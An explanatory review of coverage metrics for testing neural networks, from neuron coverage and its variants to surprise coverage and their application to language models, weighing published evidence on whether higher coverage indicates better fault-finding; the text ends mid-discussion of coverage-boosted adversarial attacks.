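# Validity of Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks

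## How coverage inside a neural network is measured

Coverage metrics for neural networks measure how much of a network's internal activity a set of test inputs has exercised. Software engineers adapted the idea from code coverage, which measures how much of an ordinary program its tests have run. A tester feeds the inputs to the network, records the outputs of its internal units, and reduces them to a percentage or a count. The earliest of these metrics, neuron coverage, dates from 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gathers 89 papers on the subject published up to April 2025. Testers use the metrics to judge whether a test set is thorough enough, to guide the search for new inputs, and to choose which inputs are worth labeling by hand.

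Some researchers take a high coverage score as evidence of thorough testing. Others report that raising the score does little to expose faults, and some of these critics blame the units that the scores count and propose better ones. Much of this disagreement depends on how the scores are defined, because two scores with the same name can count quite different things.

### Code coverage

An ordinary program consists of statements, which the computer carries out in order, and branches, points where the program takes one route or another depending on a condition. For example, a program might charge 5 euros for a parcel and add 10 euros if the parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes. A single test with a 25-kilogram parcel executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of branch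 outcomes that at least one test produces. The same test reaches only 50% branch coverage because it doesn't take the route without the surcharge. Adding a test with a 3-kilogram parcel raises branch coverage to 100%.

Now suppose the tester tries only the 3-kilogram parcel. The line that adds the surcharge never runs, so the test can't expose a mistake there, such as 100 typed instead of 10. The coverage report identifies the untested line. But full coverage doesn't show that the code is correct, because both parcels would get the right price even if the surcharge ought to begin at exactly 20 kilograms.

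One stricter criterion for programs with complicated conditions is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Guidance for avionics software applies it to the most critical code. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) includes an example with three conditions that takes four tests.

### Neurons, layers and attacks

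A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) lists 52 neurons for LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and 94,059 for ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A test suite is the set of inputs on which a tester tries the network.

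Code coverage is of little use for testing neural networks because the program that runs a network is a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and almost any input runs nearly all of it. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) observe in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that every test executes almost every neuron, and that behaviour differs only because the output values differ. The designer of a coverage criterion for networks therefore has to choose which values count as exercising a neuron. Code coverage requires no such choice because a line of code either runs or does not.

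Many studies judge coverage using adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the network gives a wrong answer. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language model that decides whether two questions mean the same. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped it from "not equivalent" to "equivalent". The input with "medicwne" is an adversarial example, while the one with "Htow" is a noise sample, a similarly altered input that leaves the prediction unchanged. For chat models, the usual attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

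### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test suite. Raw activations differ in size from layer to layer, so testers often rescale them first. Write $a_n(x)$ for the raw activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. The min-max scaled activation is

$$s_n(x) = \frac{a_n(x) - \min_{m} a_m(x)}{\max_{m} a_m(x) - \min_{m} a_m(x)}$$

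where $m$ runs over all neurons in the same layer as $n$. The least active neuron of the layer gets 0 and the most active gets 1. With $N$ for the set of all neurons, $T$ for the test suite and $t$ for the threshold,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ s_n(x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is at least one", so a single activating input is enough to cover a neuron. Some papers print $\forall$ ("for all") instead. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reproduce the original 2017 formula that way in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Taken literally, this version would count only the neurons that fire on every input, and adding inputs could never raise the score. Usman and colleagues give the sensible reading in words, that a neuron must be activated "at least by one of the test inputs".

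Because a neuron's scaled value depends on the other neurons in its layer, the neuron can cross the threshold without any change in its own output if the layer's largest output falls. The most active neuron in a layer gets a scaled value of 1 for any input, even an image of random dots.

A layer of four neurons and two inputs are enough to work through the definition by hand. The scaled activations are:

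| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Input B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, input A covers neurons 3 and 4, and input B covers neurons 1 and 3. Together they cover three of the four neurons, so neuron coverage (NC) is 75%. At a threshold of 0.25, input A also covers neuron 2, and NC rises to 100%. At 0.75, only neurons 1 and 4 are covered, and NC falls to 50%. Under the literal "for all inputs" formula, NC at 0.5 would be 25%, since only neuron 3 exceeds the threshold on both inputs.

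### Saturation and the choice of threshold

At the threshold of 0.25, the two inputs already bring NC to 100%. It would stay there even if a tester added ten thousand more inputs, including every kind of failure the network is capable of. A criterion is saturated when a few inputs bring it close to its maximum, so that testers can no longer use it to distinguish a small test suite from a large one or a careful one from a careless one.

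Real networks saturate in the same way. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0 with two corner-case inputs from a guided search, and kept finding wrong answers afterward. Ten random inputs reached an average of only 30.5% over three networks of the LeNet family, so the speed of saturation depends on how the tester picks the inputs. Usman and colleagues found that 10% of the standard test set was enough to bring neuron coverage of LeNet-5 to its maximum. The remaining images drove neurons into new ranges of values without raising the score.

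A higher threshold delays saturation, but the score then depends heavily on the threshold. The table gives neuron coverage in percent on ordinary test data. The figures for LeNet-1 and ResNet20 (an image classifier) come from Usman and colleagues, and those for the language models BERT and Llama-2 come from Ren and colleagues.

| Network | Test inputs | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 (image networks) or 0.25 (language models) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
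|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 10,000 | 100 | 61.9 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| ResNet20 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 14.0 |
| BERT | 5,000 | no figure | 100 | 99.9 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | 5,000 | no figure | 96.6 | 60.3 | 37.1 |

On the same two test sets, ResNet20 looks far better tested than LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0.5 but worse tested at 0.75. Nothing in either network shows which threshold is right. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as an open issue in the early research and run their experiments at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

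### Finer criteria for single neurons

Ma and colleagues replaced the single threshold with limits from the training data. They ran the whole training set through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activation, $low_n$ and $high_n$. The interval between them is the neuron's ordinary working range, and activations outside it are corner cases.

K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) measures how thoroughly a suite explores the ordinary range. It cuts the range of each neuron into $k$ equal sections $S_1^n, \dots, S_k^n$ and gives the share of all sections that at least one input reaches:

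$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : \exists x \in T,\ a_n(x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) look outside the range. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that exceed $high_n$ for at least one test input, and $L$ the set of neurons that fall below $low_n$ for at least one. Then

$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2 \times |N|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

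The same eight numbers can also be treated as raw activations, assuming each neuron ranged from 0 to 0.8 on the training data. With $k = 2$, each neuron's range has a lower section up to 0.4 and an upper section above it. The two inputs reach the lower section of neurons 1, 2 and 4 and the upper section of neuron 3. That is four of the eight sections, so KMNC is 50%. Neurons 1 and 4 each exceed 0.8 once, and no neuron falls below 0. NBC is therefore two of eight limits, or 25%, and SNAC is two of four upper limits, or 50%.

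Full coverage is harder to reach under these criteria than under NC. An input puts each neuron into one section at most, so a single input can never bring KMNC above $1/k$, as Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) point out in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. But KMNC adds another setting to choose, the number of sections $k$. On LeNet-1, Usman and colleagues measured 95.0% with 10 sections and 60.2% with 1,000. Ma and colleagues also tried 10,000 sections with the 10,000 test images and got 37.3%. To reach 100% at that setting, every image would have to land in a different section for every neuron, which no realistic test set will do.

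Scores for NBC and SNAC are usually low on ordinary data because a test set that resembles the training set seldom pushes a neuron past the limits derived from the training set. Usman and colleagues found NBC between 0.6% and 5.6% for five networks on their standard test sets. Low scores mean that the test data look like the training data. They are also evidence of a gap in the testing only if realistic inputs could exceed those limits.

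### Groups of neurons

The criteria described so far measure coverage of individual neurons. Ren and colleagues divide the remaining criteria into those based on groups of neurons within one layer and those based on groups that span several layers.

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) works within the layer. For each input it picks out the $k$ most active neurons of each layer, and the score is the share of neurons that at least one input has put into such a top group:

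$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k) = \frac{|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} \mathrm{top}_k(x,i)|}{|N|}$$

Here $i$ runs over the layers. In the example with $k = 2$, the two most active neurons are 3 and 4 for input A and 1 and 3 for input B, so three of the four neurons are covered and TKNC is 75%. TKNC needs no threshold and no training data, but it also saturates. In the LeNet-5 experiment, it reached its maximum after 10% of the test set, as NC did.

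A related score, top-k neuron patterns, counts the distinct combinations of top neurons over all layers. The example has two such combinations. This score has the opposite weakness. When Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through two large image classifiers, each produced 4,999 different patterns, even with $k = 1$, so the score did little more than count the photographs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which also takes the layer as its unit and scores how the activations in a layer vary together over the test suite.

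Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Two inputs cover such a pair under their sign-sign criterion if the earlier neuron switches on or off between one input and the other, all other neurons in its layer keep their state, and the later neuron also switches. Three variants replace one or both switches with a large enough change in value. Few pairs of test inputs meet the sign-sign conditions. Usman and colleagues loosened the criterion from single neurons to groups of them, and still measured sign-sign coverage of only 6% to 44% on standard test sets. Other criteria extend the idea from pairs of neurons to whole paths through many layers, but the number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ren and colleagues left these criteria out of their experiments on language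 models.

### Surprise coverage

Kim and colleagues instead measure how much an input differs from the training data. They record the activations of a chosen set of neurons as a list, called the activation trace, and compare it with the traces of the training inputs.

The distance-based measure defines the surprise of a new input as the ratio $dist_a / dist_b$. The first distance, $dist_a$, runs from the new input's trace to the nearest training trace for which the network gives the same answer. The second, $dist_b$, runs from that training trace to the nearest training trace with a different answer. If $dist_a$ is 3 and $dist_b$ is 6, the surprise is 0.5. A value above 1 means that the new trace is farther from the nearest training trace in its own class than that training trace is from another class. The likelihood-based measure estimates the density of training traces around the new trace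 and takes the negative logarithm of that density. It also suits tasks without classes, such as predicting a steering angle.

Surprise coverage (SC) turns the measure into a score for a whole suite. The tester sets an upper bound $U$, divides the interval from 0 to $U$ into $n$ equal bands, and counts the bands that contain at least one input:

$$\mathrm{SC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of bands that at least one input reaches}}{n}$$

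With an upper bound of 2 and four bands, three inputs with surprises of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 cover two bands, 0 to 0.5 and 1 to 1.5, so SC is 50%. An input with a surprise of 5 adds nothing because it is above the bound. Kim and colleagues need the bound because surprise has no natural maximum, and because a very surprising input may be irrelevant, like a photograph of a traffic sign in a test of an animal classifier. Each input falls into at most one band, so a suite needs at least as many inputs as bands to reach 100% SC, whereas two inputs can be enough to reach 100% NC.

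### Reading activations from a transformer

The definitions above assume one activation per neuron per input, but this does not hold for transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Every internal unit produces one number per token, and the tester has to decide which units to count as neurons and how to combine each unit's values across tokens.

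Ren and colleagues count two sets of values as neurons in the attention part: the joined outputs of the attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) and the final output that the block computes from them. In the feed-forward part, they count the intermediate values and the final output. They leave out the query, key and value numbers because they regard these as only ingredients for computing attention. They then average each neuron's value over all tokens of the input.

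The averaging follows a practice from image networks, where a unit applies the same weights at many positions and produces a map of values. *DeepTest* (2017), a tool for testing self-driving software, averages that map into a single number and compares it with a threshold of 0.2. The average is steady, but it can hide a high output on only a few tokens. A neuron that outputs 1.0 on one token and 0 on nineteen others averages 0.05, which is below every threshold that Ren and colleagues use.

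Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, take the last token of the user's query as their reference point and, in a separate experiment, compare it with the tokens the model generates in reply. In the models they test, each token has access only to the tokens before it, so only the last token can carry information about the whole query. They set a separate NC threshold for each of four models, from 0.1 for the smallest to 50 for the largest, because the models differ in size and activation function, which both affect how activations are distributed.

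These choices change the result a great deal. At a threshold of 0.25, Zhou and colleagues report neuron coverage (NC) for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 of 51% in the attention parts and 77% in the feed-forward parts. Ren and colleagues, at the same nominal threshold, report 96.6% for their Llama-2. The two groups differed in the inputs they used, the number of inputs and how they merged tokens, and Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on specific tasks, so the percentages are not comparable even though both are called NC.

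Some criteria are infeasible for models with very large training sets. KMNC, NBC and SNAC require a pass over the training data, and surprise coverage also requires the stored traces. Zhou and colleagues found that the internal states from 8,000 queries, equivalent to 0.0002% of the training data, took up 5.2 terabytes. The five criteria they kept were NC, the two top-k scores, NLC, and a score that counts clusters of similar activations. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the same five in *RACC*. Ren and colleagues did compute KMNC, NBC and SNAC for Llama-2. Their classification tasks have training sets of 25,000 to 550,000 examples, which are small enough to profile, but activation limits from such a set presumably don't describe the model's activations on the far larger body of text it was first trained on.

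### Three tests of validity

A useful coverage score should rise when a test suite tests more of what matters and stay the same otherwise. Three tests check whether a score does this.

A valid score should stay stable when the meaning of the inputs stays the same. For example, adding "Name the capital city of France" to a suite that already contains "What is the capital of France?" should hardly change coverage, because the new question tests nothing new. Zhou and colleagues require this of coverage metrics for language models. Wei and colleagues add that harmless prompts should not raise the score of a safety test suite.

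Coverage should also rise when the tester adds inputs that make the network fail, and by more than it does for the same number of inputs that cause no failure. This comparison is necessary because almost any new input can raise coverage a little. Ren and colleagues include it in their experiments by using equal-sized sets of original inputs, noise samples and adversarial examples.

These two demands can conflict. A reader understands a question with "medicine" misspelled as "medicwne" just as well as the original. The score should therefore stay the same because the meaning is unchanged, but it should also rise because the misspelling counts as an attack. A criterion can satisfy both demands only if it responds to changes in how the network handles the input and ignores changes that only alter the input's appearance.

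Finally, a test suite should get about the same score when developers retrain the same design from a new random start or on updated data. Otherwise, they would have to justify a target such as "90% coverage" again after every update. Zhou and colleagues set a related requirement that a criterion should behave consistently across models. Published figures give some reason for concern. For LeNet-1 on the standard set of 10,000 digit images, Ma and colleagues report NBC of 43.3%, and Usman and colleagues report 0.87%. The two groups tested separately trained copies with different software, so retraining alone may not explain the gap.

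## The case for coverage as a measure of thorough testing

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. They argued that a neural network's rules, unlike those of an ordinary program, come from training rather than from a programmer. These rules lie in the weights that connect the neurons, so they argued that a tester who wants to know which rules the tests have exercised should look at the neurons.

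Their example is a small network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One neuron responds to noses and another to red. Ordinary test pictures rarely activate both strongly at once, but a picture of a clown would. If the network classifies the clown as a car, a tester who never tries such a picture will miss the error.

The clown example also shows a gap in neuron coverage (NC). A photograph of a face activates the nose neuron and a photograph of a red car activates the red neuron, so NC counts both as covered even if the tests include no clown. Only a criterion based on combinations of neurons would detect the missing test.

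Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and measure the network's accuracy on it. Ma and colleagues object that this accuracy depends heavily on how well the test data represent the inputs the network will receive. For example, a driving network could score 99% on a test set with no night scenes, and the score would not show that they were missing.

Coverage metrics sort test inputs by the internal activity they cause in a neural network. Ma and colleagues reason that tests spread over many kinds of activity are more likely to find different defects than the same number of tests from one kind. Coverage also gives testers a target, as code coverage does for conventional software. A European standard for space software, for example, requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality. A program can also search for inputs that fill gaps in coverage,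 because it can calculate how a small change to an input would alter any neuron's output.

The case for coverage assumes that a test suite with higher coverage finds more faults, or more kinds of fault, than a suite of the same size with lower coverage.

### DeepXplore: searching for disagreement

DeepXplore is a tool that generates test inputs for several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input that all of them put in the same class $c$, picks one network $F_j$ at random, and alters the input to increase

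$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron $n$ that no test has activated. The first two terms favor inputs for which the chosen network assigns $c$ a low probability and the others assign it a high one. The last term favors inputs that activate $n$, which increases coverage. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms.

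Suppose three networks each give a probability of 0.9 that an image shows a 7, and the neuron's output is 0. With $\lambda_1$ = 1 and $\lambda_2$ = 0.1, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. If altering the image changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 and the neuron's output to 2, the sum rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. The tool makes many small changes of this kind until the networks disagree. Constraints keep the images realistic, for instance by allowing only changes in brightness or small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens.

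Pei and colleagues tried this on 15 networks for five tasks: reading digits, recognizing photographs, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, they found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused disagreement. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Nobody had to label the inputs by hand, because when networks disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

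These failures show that the search works, but the evidence for neuron coverage is separate. Ten random inputs achieved 100% code coverage of every network, while neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 stayed below 34%. Pei and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of digit images from the same class with 100 pairs from different classes. Each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons in LeNet-5. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared only 46. So the set of active neurons reflects what is in the image, although that doesn't yet connect coverage with faults.

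Pei and colleagues came closer to doing so when they ran the search on 2,000 digit images with the coverage term off ($\lambda_2 = 0$) and on ($\lambda_2 = 1$), and repeated the comparison twice.

| Run | NC, off → on | Average pixel change from the original, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
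| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

With the coverage term on, the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements, and the inputs were more diverse. Pei and colleagues consider diversity a better measure than the raw count, because a tester can produce any number of failing images by making tiny changes to one of them. But they measured diversity as the distance in pixels between each new image and its original. An image can be far from its original and still fail for the same reason as the others, so the experiment doesn't show that coverage led to more kinds of fault.

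They also trained three digit-recognition networks further on 100 of the generated inputs, which improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than the same number of random or adversarial inputs did. That result supports the tool as a whole, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from coverage and how much came from the search for disagreement.

### DeepGauge: coverage before and after attacks

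Ma and colleagues thought neuron coverage was too coarse to reveal defects, partly because it applies the same threshold to neurons whose outputs vary over very different ranges. They tested their finer criteria on three digit classifiers and two large photo classifiers. For each network, they measured the coverage of ordinary test images, then generated an equal number of adversarial examples and measured the coverage of both sets together.

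They used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel once by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) does this repeatedly in smaller steps. JSMA alters a few influential pixels, and the Carlini/Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds. The table shows some of the results, in percent, with 10,000 sections for k-multisection coverage (KMNC).

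| Network and attack added | KMNC | NBC | SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, JSMA | 39.7 → 52.3 | 9.1 → 16.2 | 13.5 → 27.7 |
| ResNet-50, BIM | 22.8 → 29.6 | 4.1 → 11.5 | 4.7 → 13.1 |
| ResNet-50, Carlini/Wagner | 22.8 → 29.4 | 4.1 → 4.7 | 4.7 → 5.4 |
| VGG-19, Carlini/Wagner | 13.5 → 18.5 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 4.6 → 4.7 |

NC, by contrast, was almost the same with and without the adversarial examples at all four thresholds Ma and colleagues tried. They concluded that their criteria capture a difference between inputs the network handles correctly and inputs it gets wrong, and that raising coverage could therefore improve the chance of finding defects.

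The rise in KMNC is weak evidence that coverage measures thorough testing, because the test suite also doubled in size. With 10,000 sections per neuron, 5,000 images can reach at most half of them, while 10,000 images could reach them all. On ResNet-50, KMNC rose by about the same amount for every attack, as one would expect if much of the increase came from the number of images. Adding ordinary photographs might have raised it nearly as much, and later experiments checked this possibility by adding noise samples.

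Boundary coverage is more informative. On ResNet-50, neuron boundary coverage (NBC) nearly tripled with BIM but barely changed with the Carlini/Wagner attack, although both attacks make the network fail. Ma and colleagues suggest that the Carlini/Wagner changes are too small to affect the network's internal activity much. If so, boundary coverage responds to how far an attack pushes the activations, and a tester who relied on it would undervalue the subtler attack. Ma and colleagues concede that higher coverage does not necessarily mean new defects, in networks or in ordinary software.

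### Pairs of neurons, after the aviation rule

Sun and colleagues addressed combinations of neurons with MC/DC-style criteria for neuron pairs. They argue that a network builds complex features from simpler ones, so tests should exercise both the presence of each feature and the effect of the simpler features on the more complex ones.

One worked example has three neurons in one layer and one in the next. The table gives each neuron's total before ReLU, and a neuron counts as on if its total is zero or more.

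| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Between the two inputs, neuron 1 and the later neuron switch off, while neurons 2 and 3 keep their state. The two inputs therefore cover the pair of neuron 1 and the later neuron under the sign-sign criterion. Sun and colleagues take two such tests as evidence that the earlier neuron independently affects the later one.

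The arithmetic in their own example doesn't support that. The later neuron's total is 2 times the output of neuron 1, minus 7 times that of neuron 2, plus that of neuron 3. If only neuron 1 had changed, the total would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. It fell to −14 because the output of neuron 2 rose from 0 to 2 while neuron 2 stayed on. This can't happen in ordinary MC/DC, because a condition that stays true has not changed, whereas a neuron's output can change a great deal while the neuron stays on.

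The names of the three variants describe the earlier neuron first. In value-sign coverage, for example, the earlier neuron changes value and the later neuron switches. The tester decides what counts as a substantial change in value.

Sun and colleagues then order the criteria by strictness. One criterion subsumes another if every test suite that reaches 100% on it must also reach 100% on the other. For example, sign-sign coverage subsumes NC at a threshold of zero, because a neuron that has to switch on or off between two inputs must be on for one of them. The table gives the relations they prove and those that follow directly. The relations for the value criteria hold only for a suitable definition of a substantial change.

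| Full coverage under this criterion | guarantees full coverage under |
|---|---|
| KMNC | NC |
| Sign-sign | NC |
| Value-sign | NC, top-k coverage (TKNC) |
| Sign-value | NC, KMNC, SNAC |
| Value-value | NC, KMNC, SNAC, TKNC |
| Every possible on/off pattern of the whole network | sign-sign, NC |

Covering every on/off pattern is impractical, because even 20 neurons can have up to 1,048,576 patterns. Sun and colleagues present their criteria as a compromise between covering every pattern and neuron coverage (NC), which a few inputs can satisfy. The ordering of criteria by strictness applies only to full coverage, so it doesn't rank two suites that score 40% and 60%. A stricter criterion requires more tests, but not necessarily ones that expose faults.

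To gather evidence on faults, Sun and colleagues trained ten small neural networks to read digits and generated inputs to meet the coverage criteria. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. In the version published in 2019, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues report sign-sign coverage above 90% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 84.36% of the generated tests adversarial.

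The two sets of results come from different generators. The one for the digits solved a system of linear equations and inequalities to find the closest input to the original that met the test condition. The one for the CIFAR-10 photographs started its search with FGSM, an adversarial attack. The high share of failures on those photographs may be due more to that starting point than to the criterion.

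### Surprise as a measure of diversity

Kim and colleagues agree that a good test suite is diverse but object to counting neurons. A count gives little information about any single input, since some inputs naturally activate more neurons than others, and it does not capture how far an activation falls outside the usual range. They propose measuring diversity relative to the training data, because a network is more likely to err on unfamiliar inputs. A good suite should then range from inputs much like the training data to very different ones.

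They first checked that surprise relates to errors, and found that two classifiers were less accurate on the more surprising test images. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize adversarial examples from their distance-based surprise alone. It scored 97% to 99% on digits and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

The results depended on the layer used to measure surprise. With likelihood-based surprise from the last hidden layer of the digit reader, the score for Carlini/Wagner adversarial examples was 38%, worse than guessing, because they were less surprising than ordinary test images.

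Kim and colleagues then started with 10,000 ordinary digit images and added 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five attacks, one attack at a time. Distance-based surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, KMNC from 68.4% to 77.4%, and NC only from 42.7% to 45.5%. The researchers were reassured that surprise coverage mostly rose along with the older criteria, since otherwise it might be measuring something other than diversity. That reasoning assumes that the older criteria measure diversity. Each step also enlarged the test suite, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

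In their last experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the networks further on 100 adversarial or synthetic inputs, drawn from a narrow band of low surprise or from wider bands, and measured performance on all the inputs of that type. The best case was a digit reader under FGSM, whose accuracy was 15.6% after training on the narrowest band and 27.7% after training on the full range. They report this gain of 12 percentage points as a 77.5% improvement, which is a relative figure, and the network still failed on most of the attacks. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 settings. On CIFAR-10 under the same attack, the narrowest band did best, with 14.9% against 13.1%.

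A wide spread of surprise often helps in choosing training examples, but this doesn't show that it also makes a test suite better at finding faults. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, left open whether surprise can locate the boundaries of a model's behavior and called for more work on how surprise relates to naturally occurring errors.

### Coverage as one signal among several

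Other researchers built testing tools on these criteria before anyone had settled what a high score meant. *RobOT* (2021) describes two of these tools. DeepHunter alters randomly chosen inputs, guided by the criteria from DeepGauge, and ADAPT switches between strategies to raise the same scores. Both help find faults only to the extent that the scores indicate where faults lie. Later studies tested this by checking whether coverage correlates with the number of faults found.

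The easiest case to defend today is a more modest one, which treats coverage as a sign of diversity, to be read alongside accuracy and the number of failures found. Much of this case already appears in the founding work. Pei and colleagues wrote that high neuron coverage alone may not bring out many errors, so they combined it with a search for disagreement. Sun and colleagues expected their metrics to give experts additional insight when judging whether a dataset is adequate for a given use.

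The modest case for coverage treats it as a weak check on a test suite. If a suite leaves many neurons or activation ranges untouched, the tester has reason to look for the kinds of input that are missing. Even with a high score, the tester still has to show by other means that the suite finds faults. This modest case still requires coverage to track a kind of diversity that matters for the network's task.

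## The case that neuron coverage does not measure test quality

Critics of neuron coverage (NC) first dispute its analogy to code coverage. If no test enters a branch of a program, a bug there could go undetected. A neural network has no equivalent of an unentered branch, because nearly every input runs nearly every neuron and the answer depends on all their outputs together. Even when a neuron's activation stays below the NC threshold, the next layer still uses its output in computing weighted sums.

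Faults are also harder to locate in a network. In the parcel program, a programmer who finds 100 typed instead of 10 corrects one line and leaves the rest alone. A network's wrong answers come from the same weights as its right ones. Developers usually respond by training the network again with the failing inputs added, and this can change any of the weights. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) observe in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that the retrained network can be so different that it is practically a new one. A test that exposes a failure in a network therefore doesn't lead to a dependable repair the way it usually does in ordinary software.

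### Where the failing inputs lie

Coverage helps find faults only if failing inputs are more common in the parts of a network's activity that the tests have not reached. Li and colleagues dispute that premise in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments. They found that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, while the available natural inputs fill very little of it.

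If a tester divides each neuron's range into 10 sections, 20 neurons allow $10^{20}$ combinations of sections, and a test set of 10,000 images reaches at most 10,000 of them.

Li and colleagues conclude that the criteria are too coarse for adversarial inputs, since a region that a test has already covered can still contain adversarial examples. A correct answer on one input in the region is therefore little evidence about its neighbors. They also conclude that the criteria are too fine for natural errors, since natural inputs leave most regions empty whether or not the network handles those inputs well. To fill the empty regions, a tester has to construct artificial inputs, which may be unrelated to the errors the network will make in use.

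If failures gathered in uncovered regions, adding failing inputs to a test suite would raise coverage much more than adding harmless ones. But Ren and colleagues found almost no difference in language models. Li and colleagues suspect that the faults earlier researchers credited to high coverage came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. The DeepXplore results fit this, since the search found fewer disagreements when its coverage term was on.

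### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly whether pushing coverage up makes a test suite better. They started with two attacks, Carlini/Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated steps that increase the network's error while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. To each attack they added a term that rewards even activity within a layer. The extended Carlini/Wagner attack looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that minimizes

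$$c\,L(x+\delta) \;+\; \|\delta\| \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l} D\big(out_l(x+\delta),\,U\big)$$

The first term, $L$, is small when the network answers wrongly, and the second, $\|\delta\|$, is the size of the change. In the third term, $D$ measures how far the activations of layer $l$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, in which all neurons are equally active. Minimizing $D$ pulls the layer's neurons toward their average activation, so inactive neurons begin to fire. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this term relative to the attack, and the researchers varied it from 0 to 100,000.

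The experiments used six image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, and two networks that steer a car. Each test suite began as 100 randomly chosen images, with the same number from every class. Varying the network, the attack, the targeted layer and the settings produced 2,095 suites, with more than 200,000 images in total. The added term raised coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, NC rose on average by 17% of its original value.

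The attacks became less successful as the weight on coverage, $\lambda$, grew. On average they fooled the networks on 65% of the images when $\lambda$ was 0, 53% when it was 1, and 35% when it was 100,000.

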